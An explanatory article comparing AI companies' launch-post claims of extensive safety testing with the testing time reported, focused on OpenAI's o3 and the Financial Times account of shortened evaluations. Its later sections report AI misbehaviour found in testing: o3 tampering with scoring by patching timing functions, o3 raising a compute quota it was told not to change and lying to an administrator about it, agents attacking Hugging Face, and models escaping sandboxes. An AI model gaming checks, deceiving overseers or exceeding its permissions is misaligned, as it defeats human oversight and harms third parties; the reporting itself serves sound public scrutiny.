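# Claims of extensive safety testing in AI launch announcements, compared with the testing time reported

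## What is safety testing before release, and who does it?

AI companies test a new model for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before they release it, and they usually mention the testing when they announce the model. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much testing was done. On 16 April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released o3, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and a smaller related model, o4-mini. "We stress tested both models with our most rigorous safety program to date", OpenAI (2025) wrote in the announcement. Five days earlier the Financial Times had reported that the people who assess OpenAI's models had recently had "just days" to do so. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on the news site Investing.com. The two statements could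 both be true, depending on what "rigorous" covers and what the testers did in the time they had.

### What the tests look for

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text, then shapes how it answers in a shorter phase called post-training. Along the way, the developer saves copies of the model, known as checkpoints, which may behave differently from the version that customers eventually get.

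Testers want to know what the model can do and how it behaves. A capability evaluation is a structured test of ability, such as whether the model can break into a computer network. A high score on that test is a reason for concern, or at least for precautions such as teaching the model to refuse certain requests. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to find a model's weaknesses by making it behave harmfully. Both methods work in much the same way. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes researchers putting a series of questions or scenarios to the system and analysing the responses.

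Each company decides which abilities count as dangerous and publishes its decision in a safety framework, a policy on what it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company revised the day before it released o3, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices (people with basic technical training) meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what tools from 2021 offered. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards while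 it is still in development.

### From a nearly finished model to a release

OpenAI has published its procedure step by step, which makes it a convenient example. Other developers use different names and arrange some steps differently.

The company's own staff run the automated tests, in which software gives the model fixed tasks and scores its answers. The tasks are proxies, because nobody asks the model to build a weapon. In biology, they cover five stages from the idea of a weapon to its release, and include troubleshooting laboratory processes. OpenAI sets in advance the score at which it will suspect that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, explains that some of these tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but that passing them does not show that a model has it.

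Automated tests are easy to repeat, so a developer can run them on successive checkpoints during training. OpenAI says it relies on them partly because it now releases better models more often and wants tests that can keep up, with "periodic deeper dives" to check that the automated results mean what they seem to mean. This is a serious point in the companies' favour, because a test set that took months to write may run in an afternoon. A short run is therefore not by itself a sign of inadequate testing.

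Red-teaming takes longer where people do it by hand. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, they try misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning, and specialist teams at Google DeepMind do this alongside automated assessments. Programs can also do red-teaming. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes having teams of the company's strongest models try to escape from the closed environments in which it trains them. Red-teaming can also start before a model is finished. More than 70 outside experts helped to assess GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and OpenAI used the weaknesses in earlier checkpoints to build tests for later ones (OpenAI, 2024).

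Capability evaluations against the framework's thresholds take preparation, because a model may have an ability that a plain question does not bring out. Elicitation means getting the model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools or further training. OpenAI aims to come close to what a determined attacker could extract. Its testers use the highest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffold, which is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. Even so, the company regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". When a company reports that it did not find a dangerous ability, that result therefore depends partly on how thoroughly its testers looked.

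Outside testers are people or organisations that the developer does not employ. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways in which the company uses them:

- An outside organisation runs its own tests with its own methods. For GPT-5, released in 2025, such groups looked at hacking, deception and the planning of laboratory work, among other things. One of them was METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own.
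- Outsiders review the company's methods and results without repeating the experiments. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, because few outsiders have the computing infrastructure to repeat its tests. The review took several weeks and led to changes in the procedure.
- Specialists, for example in biology, try the model on realistic tasks from their own field and fill in surveys on how much it helped.

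OpenAI gave the outside groups early checkpoints of GPT-5, so this step too can begin before the model is final. It is the most optional step. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it will bring in outside testers "when available and feasible" if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing. NPR reports that the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it.

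In November 2026 OpenAI added an arrangement that is not tied to a particular release. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff will work inside the company. They may see checkpoints, source code and training data as each assessment requires, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

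The results then go to internal review. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, reads a report on the model's capabilities. The group can conclude that the model has crossed no threshold, conclude that it has and recommend safeguards, or ask for a deep dive, which could be expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or an outside assessment. OpenAI instructs the group to keep its requests for further action as "targeted and non-disruptive" as it can while still reducing the risk. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing.

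The company's executives decide whether to release a model. They can approve or reject the advisory group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them. Outside testers supply evidence but cannot veto a release. Executives sometimes reject or delay a release. In 2026, for example, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

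Much of this testing can overlap with training, and since 2026 OpenAI has done more of it earlier. In July of that year, during a test, its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

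The last round of testing cannot be done earlier, because in it the company tests the version it means to release, the advisory group reads the results and the executives decide. A report that testers had "days" may therefore mean days with the final version after months with earlier ones, or days in all. OpenAI sets no minimum time for any step in its framework's chapters on measuring capabilities and judging safeguards, so its rules do not show which is the case.

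### Launch post and system card

The public learns about the tests mainly from two documents written by the company, the launch post and the system card. The launch post introduces the model to a general audience and is also meant to sell it. In the one for o3, OpenAI presents benchmark scores, worked examples, costs and the dates when subscribers get access. The two paragraphs on safety contain the sentence about the "most rigorous safety program", one figure (a monitoring program flagged about 99% of the red-teamers' conversations on biological risks), the conclusion that both models stayed below High in all three categories, and a link to the system card.

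The system card is the longer technical document in which the company reports its safety tests and their results. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* attributes the finding on the thresholds to the Safety Advisory Group, while the launch post uses only "we". The format has since expanded, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate pages on tests relevant to High and to Critical biological capabilities, and on hacking, self-improvement, safeguards and the model's use inside the company.

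System cards also contain results that companies would not advertise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when working as an agent without the extra safeguards of the commercial product, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of all the models compared. Launch posts seldom include such results, and presumably most readers don't read further.

No common standard governs what goes into these reports, and they may give little detail about how a company reached its results, according to evaluators who spoke to NPR. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of the testing, the capability evaluations in each category, its reasons for releasing the model, and any other context that was decisive. This commitment does not cover the length of the testing, which the Financial Times reported on, so OpenAI can meet it in full without disclosing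 how long the testing took. Some outside testers publish their own reports, which supply part of the missing information.

### Duration, scope and independence

"Extensive testing" can refer to at least three properties of a test, and they vary separately.

Duration is the simplest measure of safety testing, but the unit matters. The access window is the calendar time between an outside tester's first access to a model and the end of its tests or the model's release. It includes weekends and doesn't show how many people worked or for how many hours. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, stated its time with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026 as "4 business days (6 calendar days)", so a headline could use either number.

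Scope covers which version of the model the testers had, which risks they examined and how hard they tried to draw out its abilities. A test of an early checkpoint may miss what later training added. Testing the release version with its refusals switched on shows how the model will behave for ordinary users, but it shows less about what the model could do for someone who gets around the refusals. Some risks fall outside the thresholds altogether. For example, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked capabilities in 2025 and now handles it through other policies.

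The independence of a safety test depends on who runs it, on what terms, and who may publish the results. Companies do much of the testing internally, according to Business Standard. Outside testers can still work under terms that tie them to the developer. OpenAI has its outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish. It offers all of them compensation, though some decline it, and the compensation never depends on the result.

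Two safety tests can take the same number of hours but differ in who runs them, which version of the model they use, what they look for and who sees the results. Suppose a company has a new model tested twice. First, two of its engineers spend half of each 40-hour week for ten weeks, or 400 hours in total, testing the model's hacking ability. They test successive checkpoints, switch off the refusals and build the model better tools. Nobody outside the company sees the results. Then ten university researchers test the release version for ten hours a day over four days, which is also 400 hours. They choose their own questions, all on biology, leave the refusals on, and may publish whatever they find without asking the company.

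The engineers' test lasted more than seventeen times as long as the researchers' test, but both took the same number of working hours. The engineers tried much harder to bring out the model's abilities, but only in hacking, and the public has to take their word for it. The researchers are independent of the company and had the version that customers will use, but they learned little about what a determined attacker could get out of it. If the company now announces "ten weeks of testing, including work by independent experts", the announcement will be accurate, but many readers will wrongly assume that the independent work lasted ten weeks.

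## What do launch announcements say about testing?

AI companies describe their safety testing in five main ways, and one sentence can combine several. They call it "extensive" or "rigorous", compare it with their own past testing, give a number, mention outsiders, or announce a result. The claims differ a lot in how much they commit the company to, which you can see by asking what fact would make each one false. About a dozen launch posts, system cards and safety updates from OpenAI and Anthropic, dating from 2024 to late 2026, show the range.

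Some of the testing mentioned in launch posts measures performance rather than safety. When OpenAI announced o3, it reported that "evaluations by external experts" had found 20 percent fewer major errors than in its earlier model o1, but those experts were judging the quality of the answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces two versions of one model, and the "prerelease testing" it describes includes trials in which the models designed electronic devices and solved problems in black-hole physics. Companies can be exact about performance tests. In footnotes to the o3 post, OpenAI gave the number of runs it had averaged on one benchmark (five) and the number of problems it had dropped from another (23), but it gave no figure for the amount of safety testing.

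### Intensity

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest language model, on 27 February 2025. In the introduction to the system card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had "conducted extensive safety evaluations prior to deployment". "Extensive" is not a specific amount, so the rest of the card is the best guide to what the company meant.

Some of the testing the card reports is substantial. OpenAI ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities throughout training and did a final round on the launched model. For hacking alone, it used more than 100 exercises and let the model try each one 16 times. Other parts look thinner. For red-teaming, OpenAI prioritized test sets from two recent models over having people attack GPT-4.5 directly, reasoning that models still did badly enough on those sets for the results to be informative. METR had access to an earlier checkpoint for seven days. Readers could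 call this testing extensive or rather modest without making a factual mistake.

A company's claim of "extensive" testing would probably be false only if it had run hardly any tests. "Rigorous" is perhaps a slightly stronger claim, since a company that knew its scoring was broken could not honestly make it. But both words are compatible with most of what a large developer is likely to do.

The words "rigorous" and "extensive" were still in use in late 2026. In its September launch post for its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI referred to "continued rigorous internal and external testing" of its protections against misuse in hacking. Goel reported in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic had carried out "extensive" safety testing before that November's release, though the adjective may be Goel's own.

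### Comparison with the company's own past

OpenAI's claim to have tested o3 with its "most rigorous safety program to date" seems to commit it to more, because the claim would be false if an earlier model had gone through a more rigorous program. But OpenAI did not explain how it measures rigour. If a company tested its new model for less time than the last one but with harder tests, whether the new program was "more rigorous" would depend on whether time or difficulty counts for more. Outsiders also know little about the earlier programs, and a company that did little testing in the past can easily beat its own record.

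OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners on 26 June 2026. Its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), similarly says that the model "launches with our most robust safety stack to date". The "stack" consists of layered protections: training the model to refuse, software that checks answers as the model produces them, reviews of suspicious accounts, and different levels of access for different customers. The claim is therefore about the safeguards and only indirectly about the testing, although a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

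A claim about safeguards is in principle easier to check, because a tester can try the same attacks on the old and the new system. It is easier still when the company names the older model and the property it compared. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra claims that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol" (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's refusals). Anyone with access to both models could test this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) similarly reports "an overall lower rate of undesirable behaviors than Sonnet 4.6". The word "overall" leaves Anthropic to decide how to weigh one bad behaviour against another, but the claim still names the older model and describes a rate that could have come out higher.

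### Quantity

A company most clearly risks being wrong when it gives numbers. In a 2024 safety update, OpenAI wrote that "more than 70 external experts" had helped to assess GPT-4o, and in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) it claimed "5,000 hours of red-teaming". These claims would be false if the real figures were, for example, 60 experts and 3,000 hours. Outsiders rarely see records of testing hours, but the records presumably exist, and an employee or testing partner who knew the real figure could contradict the company.

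An accurate count of testers may not measure how many people tested a model before its release. The GPT-4o system card reports more than 100 external red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. This count is larger than the one in the safety update, but the two need not conflict. According to the card, red-teamers had access from early March to late June 2024, and the model came out in May. The work had four phases, and only ten people took part in the first, on early checkpoints. The larger count may therefore include people who started after the release.

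The 5,000 hours of testing reported for GPT-5 also don't show how many weeks the testing took. 125 people could work that many hours in one 40-hour week, while ten people would need twelve and a half weeks. OpenAI wrote that it completed the hours "with partners", so the partners may have worked all of them or only some.

GPT-5.6 Sol's announcement has the most detailed wording of the OpenAI launches here. OpenAI wrote that it had spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses, pressure-testing the system and "hardening it against real-world attacks". This is one of the few launch posts to give a length of time, though "multiple weeks" is vague. It excludes six days but could mean two weeks or ten. The time also includes repairs, since "hardening" means fixing what the testers found. OpenAI was describing work on the protections around the model, and the sentence doesn't indicate how long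 it spent measuring what the model could do without them.

Later in the same post, OpenAI reports setting aside more than 700,000 GPU-hours for automated red-teaming, measured in hours of work by an Nvidia A100 chip. It used its own models to look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many prompts or situations. OpenAI argues that programs can try far more kinds of attack than people can, and can shorten the time between finding a weakness and fixing it. That seems right, but the GPU-hours figure, the most impressive number in the post, has almost no bearing on how many weeks the testing took, because that much computing would take about a month on 1,000 of these chips and about three days on 10,000.

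OpenAI also said that human experts from third-party testers had done extensive red-teaming and would continue during the preview, but it did not give their names or number. It acknowledged that testing had not finished, and planned to use the preview to find out whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work. It cautioned that no evaluation can represent every product setting or every multi-step attack.

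### Outside involvement

In the GPT-5 post, OpenAI named two of its red-teaming partners, both government bodies: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names UK AISI, Frontier Design and METR as testers of Anthropic's November release. The main advantage of naming testers is that an organisation that had not tested the model would be well placed to object to the false claim. The names do not show how much testing each organisation did, and OpenAI's phrase "partners like" leaves its list open-ended.

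In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentioned "external testing" without naming the testers. Such a claim would be false only if no outsider had tested the model. OpenAI could have been more specific, since its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on evaluations by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming.

OpenAI describes third-party assessments as evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations". The definition sets no minimum for time, staff or access. A short evaluation and a long one could both count, so the definition does little to strengthen an announcement's claim of third-party testing.

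Readers can also mistake a mention of government for a claim of government testing. In the GPT-5.6 Sol post, OpenAI wrote that it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the US government before the launch, and had restricted the preview at the government's request. Such a briefing can strongly affect a release, but it is not a test, and OpenAI did not claim it was.

### Outcome

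Some launch announcements include test findings. OpenAI announced that o3 and o4-mini "remain below the Framework's 'High' threshold in all three categories" and that GPT-5.6 Sol "does not cross the Cyber Critical threshold". A test result beyond the threshold would be strong evidence against either claim. OpenAI publishes the thresholds and many of the results, so outsiders have a basis for disputing such claims.

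OpenAI introduced the o3 result with "we have determined", so the sentence is about the company's conclusion and would remain true even if that conclusion turned out to be mistaken. The sentence about GPT-5.6 Sol is bolder because it is about the model itself, and it could be false even if OpenAI reported every test correctly. As evidence, OpenAI cited tests on Chromium and Firefox, the software behind widely used web browsers. The model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not put together a complete working attack on its own "under the conditions tested". OpenAI conceded that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

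OpenAI called its GPT-4.5 evaluations "extensive" and reported in the same sentence that it "did not find any significant increase in safety risk compared to existing models". Weak testing is more likely to miss an increase in risk, so such a statement could be true even if the risk had risen. The word "extensive" should reassure readers that the testing was thorough, but it is the hardest part of the sentence to check.

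Sometimes the reported outcome is partly a decision. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This was a precaution, and no single test result would have shown it to be false. Other outcome claims have no threshold. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) opens by calling Fable 5 "safe for general use". It explains that an older model will answer queries on some risky topics, and that Anthropic tuned these safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". These details are useful, but they do not tell readers how much harm would make "safe" untrue.

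Companies also announce results that sound alarming. OpenAI said in its launch post that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Such admissions are probably more credible than reassurances, although a company that sells tools to security teams may not mind people knowing that its model is good at hacking.

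### The phrases side by side

The last three columns of the table cover the passage around each phrase, and other parts of the document where the entry mentions them.

| Company and model | Date | Phrase | Kind | Duration | Version tested | Outside safety testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o (safety update) | 2024 | "More than 70 external experts" | Quantity, outside involvement | No | "Earlier checkpoints", no details | Number, no names |
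| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 (system card) | 27 February 2025 | "extensive safety evaluations" | Intensity | Not in the introduction; seven days for METR later in the card | Not in the introduction; several checkpoints later in the card | Not in the introduction; METR and Apollo Research later in the card |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | "most rigorous safety program to date"; below "High" | Comparison, outcome | No | No | No |
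| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | "rigorously tested"; "5,000 hours of red-teaming"; "partners like the CAISI and UK AISI" | Intensity, quantity, outside involvement | Hours of work, no dates | "GPT‑5 thinking", no checkpoint | CAISI, UK AISI |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | "most robust safety stack to date"; "multiple weeks"; "does not cross the Cyber Critical threshold" | Comparison, quantity, outcome | "Multiple weeks", no dates | No checkpoint | Mentioned, no names |
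| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | "overall lower rate of undesirable behaviors" | Comparison, outcome | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | "rigorous internal and external testing" | Intensity, outside involvement | No | Without production safeguards in some hacking tests; no checkpoint | Mentioned, no names |

In its launch posts for o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI did not give the start and end dates of safety testing or identify the checkpoints that testers used. Readers have to turn to system cards or the testers themselves to find out how long testers had access. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is unusually exact, dating SecureBio's first access to 26 October and its final report to 13 November, four days before the release.

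### Has the wording become more specific?

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had become more specific about results and automated tests. In the GPT-6 Astra launch post, OpenAI described a new test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will attack targets without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. The accompanying safety overview adds a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), according to Help Net Security. Most of them could only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, released five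 months earlier.

OpenAI's launch posts have not become steadily more specific about who tested the model and for how long. In 2024 the company already stated how many outside experts it had used. Of its launch posts in the table, the one for GPT-5, from August 2025, gives the most information about outside testers. Ten months later OpenAI gave a rough duration for GPT-5.6 Sol but no names, and for GPT-6 Astra it again described the testing only with an adjective. The large numbers given in 2026 mostly count tasks and computing time, which makes sense given how much of the testing is now automatic, but they don't show when the outside tests took place.

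These dozen or so documents come from only two companies and are not a random sample. They don't support conclusions about how Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI describe their testing, or about what launch posts were like in 2023. Several are well known for their claims about testing, so striking phrases are probably more common among them than in launch posts generally. A collection of phrases about testing also leaves out announcements that don't mention testing.

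## What was reported about the testing of o3, and does the launch post conflict with it?

OpenAI's launch post for o3 and the Financial Times report on its testing don't strictly contradict each other. OpenAI claimed to have used its "most rigorous safety program to date", while the newspaper's sources complained that they had too little time for their tests. Both can be right if a safety program includes more than tests. But many readers would take OpenAI's claim to mean that it had tested o3 more thoroughly than any earlier model. There is evidence against that, although the most direct evidence comes from anonymous sources.

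### From the announcement to the release

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. Its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that day, "We are starting safety testing & red teaming now" (TechCrunch, *OpenAI announces new o3 model*, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, planned to release o3-mini, a smaller model, towards the end of January and o3 some time after that. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days after the announcement. If testing began in December and continued, "just days" cannot describe all of the testing.

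On the day of the announcement, OpenAI also invited safety and security researchers to test its coming models. In *Early access for safety testing*, it asked them to apply by 10 January 2025 and suggested that they build new evaluations or produce controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model might cause serious harm. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini* (2024), applicants sent links to their papers and code and chose between o3 and o3-mini, but OpenAI warned on the form that o3 would not be available for several weeks.

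The early access offer shows that OpenAI was willing to let outsiders look at its models before release, but the offer is weak evidence of how much testing o3 received. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) mention o3-mini by name but not o3, and neither the offer nor the terms give the number of places or a date when researchers would get o3. OpenAI could withdraw access without notice, and the researchers did not have to give feedback, so someone could have found a serious weakness and never told the company. OpenAI described early access as "not a replacement" for its formal safety testing and red-teaming.

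### What the Financial Times reported

The Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) on 11 April 2025, with a subheading about testers' concerns that OpenAI was rushing out its technology "without sufficient safeguards". Its eight sources were OpenAI staff and outside testers. According to ZDNET's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), they told the newspaper that they had been given "just days" to evaluate new models, when they would normally have had "several months".

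Some testers had less than a week, but summaries of the report differ slightly on what this means. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* presents it as the time OpenAI sometimes gives its evaluators. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* connects it specifically to o3, which OpenAI was thought to be preparing to release as soon as the following week. The difference matters because a tester with less than a week left before the release may have started some time earlier.

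For comparison, testers had up to six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A person familiar with that work said the tests found some dangerous capabilities two months in. If so, a tester who had only days might have missed them. The same person accused OpenAI of "just not prioritising public safety at all". Someone involved in testing o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." This tester called the situation "a recipe for disaster" and thought OpenAI wanted the model out faster because demand had grown.

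The newspaper also questioned whether OpenAI tested specially fine-tuned versions of its newest models, and whether it tested the same versions that it released. Giving every tester six months would not have resolved these questions, because they are about what OpenAI tested.

Eight sources is a good number for a story of this kind, and because some worked inside OpenAI and others outside it, they are less likely to have been repeating a single office grievance. They had an obvious reason to stay anonymous, since OpenAI has its outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements. At least some of them seem to have been well informed, as o3 did come out the following week.

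Still, because the sources are anonymous, we don't know which tests the eight people ran, whether all of them worked on o3, or whether they counted their days from the first version they saw or from the last. We also don't know how typical they were, since testers who are unhappy with their deadlines are presumably more likely to talk to a newspaper. The report is good evidence that some people had only days for some tests, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI completed all its testing in days. The remark about "more thorough" testing in the past is a judgement by someone who may have seen only one part of the work.

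### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI defended its faster schedule by saying it had automated some of the tests and could therefore spend less time on them, according to Windows Central. If that paraphrase is accurate, anonymous sources are not the only evidence that testing time was reduced, and the dispute is about whether the reduction did any harm. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reports that OpenAI maintained it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

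The argument about automation is a good one, because software can run many trials side by side, day and night, and comparing only the number of days misses much of that work. As with GPT-4.5, OpenAI had o3 and o4-mini each try more than 100 hacking exercises 16 times, or over 1,600 attempts per model, according to their system card. It also built two simulated computer networks for the models to break into. In the harder one, which imitated a small online shop, it ran 30 trials with no help, 30 with hints and 30 with part of the solution supplied. Neither model could break in without part of the solution.

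But OpenAI's automation mainly speeds up OpenAI's own tests. An outside organisation with its own methods still needs just as long to set up its tasks, run them and interpret the results. OpenAI's staff also have to notice when a model does something that nobody wrote a test for. The eight sources included outside testers, so Heidecke answered only part of the complaint.

His reply is also more modest than the launch post that followed a few days later. A company can balance speed and thoroughness well and still test less thoroughly than it used to, for example because it decided it had been too slow before. But that company could not truthfully claim that its latest tests were its most thorough ever.

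### Did testers really have six months with GPT-4?

The Financial Times report was striking because it contrasted six months with a few days. OpenAI's own descriptions suggest that testing was only part of the work done in those six months. In its launch post, *GPT-4*, OpenAI wrote that it had "spent 6 months iteratively aligning GPT‑4", using lessons from adversarial testing and from ChatGPT. Fortune (2023), citing Ryan Lowe, who co-led the company's alignment team, described six months of fine-tuning for safety and ease of use. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI wrote of "working across the organization" for more than six months to make the model safer.

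According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts that month. It then repeatedly tested and changed the model until the release in March 2023. GPT-4's six months are thus roughly the whole interval between the end of training and the release, while the "days" in the 2025 report are the time that individual testers had. A fairer comparison would use the same interval for both models, but OpenAI has not said when o3 finished training. The nearest available figure is the 117 days between o3's announcement and its release. That is shorter than GPT-4's six months or more, but the difference is much smaller than the one between months and days.

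The people who tested GPT-4 also worked on it part time. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, an earlier Financial Times article, reported that OpenAI had hired 50 experts to attack the model over six months and that each spent between 10 and 40 hours on it, for a total of 500 to 2,000 hours. Forty hours is one working week, so a typical GPT-4 tester may have spent no more time on the model than a tester who had "days" with o3.

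Those hours still produced useful results. Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering, got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon, and OpenAI used the team's findings to retrain the model before the launch. Because the work was spread over months, testers could also see whether the changes helped. Those who looked at national security found that the answers became considerably safer. Many of the testers Murgia interviewed thought OpenAI had assessed the model rigorously.

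One of her interviewees, Nathan Labenz, has since given a much less flattering account in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*. He says he got access to GPT-4 in August 2022 because his video software company, Waymark, was an OpenAI customer, and then asked to join the red team. He recalls that only half of the roughly 30 participants were engaged, and that most had little skill at writing prompts, so they repeatedly underestimated the model. By his account, OpenAI gave them little direction or feedback and told them nothing about its launch plans.

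Labenz writes that he worked on the project for 80 hours a week for two months. His total of roughly 700 hours is far above Murgia's range of 10 to 40 hours, and more than the whole team's total under the lowest reading of her figures. Either her range left him out or one of the two accounts is inaccurate. Late in the project, OpenAI gave the team a version that was supposed to refuse unsafe requests, but it did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

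He then asked OpenAI whether it had set any conditions for releasing the model, but the company would not tell him. After he took his concerns to a member of the board, OpenAI removed him from the red team for talking to people outside the company.

Labenz's account should be read with some caution, because he is a single witness who fell out with the people running the project. But he puts his name to it, and he isn't hostile to OpenAI. He supported the release of GPT-4 and later praised the company for balancing the spread of AI with investment in safety. He may have counted fewer participants because he left before others joined. His criticisms are also compatible with the testimony in Murgia's article, because the testers who called the assessment rigorous may have been judging the improvement in the finished model, which he did not see while on the team.

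The timing of its final tests also makes GPT-4 a less clear-cut benchmark. OpenAI dates its internal adversarial testing of the launch version to 10 March 2023, days before the release. It had already tested several similar versions, but a critic who counted only the final one could have reported in 2023 that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for "days".

Six months is therefore a better measure of how much opportunity OpenAI had to find problems late and still fix them than of how much work went into testing GPT-4. The company evidently valued that opportunity at the time, since it wrote in April 2023 that it had waited more than six months to deploy GPT-4 and that "it may sometimes be necessary to take longer than that".

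### METR's 15 days

The best evidence about how long o3 was tested comes from OpenAI and from a tester that spoke on the record. OpenAI writes in the system card that METR evaluated earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini, and that this work "spanned 15 days". That period includes at most eleven working days, and METR evaluated both models in it.

METR found that o3 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. For o4-mini, the figure was an hour and a quarter. Both results were higher than METR had projected from earlier models.

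METR also found that o3 sometimes cheated through reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is scored, without doing what the task was meant to measure. METR detected attempts at this in about 1% of o3's task attempts, but the rate varied a lot from task to task. When asked to make an operation on a graphics chip run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. One of its methods was to patch the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short run. METR gave successful cheating of this kind a score of zero.

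Although 15 days were enough to discover something important about the model, METR was open about the limits of its work. "This evaluation was conducted in a relatively short time", it wrote, as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It had used only "simple agent scaffolds", and it expected that more effort at elicitation would produce higher scores. Because this is a named organisation's public statement about its own work, it is firmer evidence than anything in the Financial Times report, although it is also milder.

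METR did not consider its results a sign that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, and its statement should not be read as a warning against the release. Two of its reservations would have remained even with another month of testing. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but cautioned that such behaviour might not be visible in the model's outputs. It also argued that testing a model's capabilities before deployment is not enough by itself to manage the risks.

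OpenAI names five outside organisations in the system card, including METR. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body that later became CAISI, had access to test the models' capabilities in hacking and biology. Its British counterpart examined those areas and chemistry, as well as the models' ability to act on their own and an early version of the safeguards.

Apollo Research looked for deception. In one test, the model had a quota of 100 computing credits and instructions not to change it. It raised the quota to 500, and when an administrator asked about this, it falsely replied that it had stayed within the limit. Pattern Labs, a security firm, tested o3 on 36 hacking challenges. It solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

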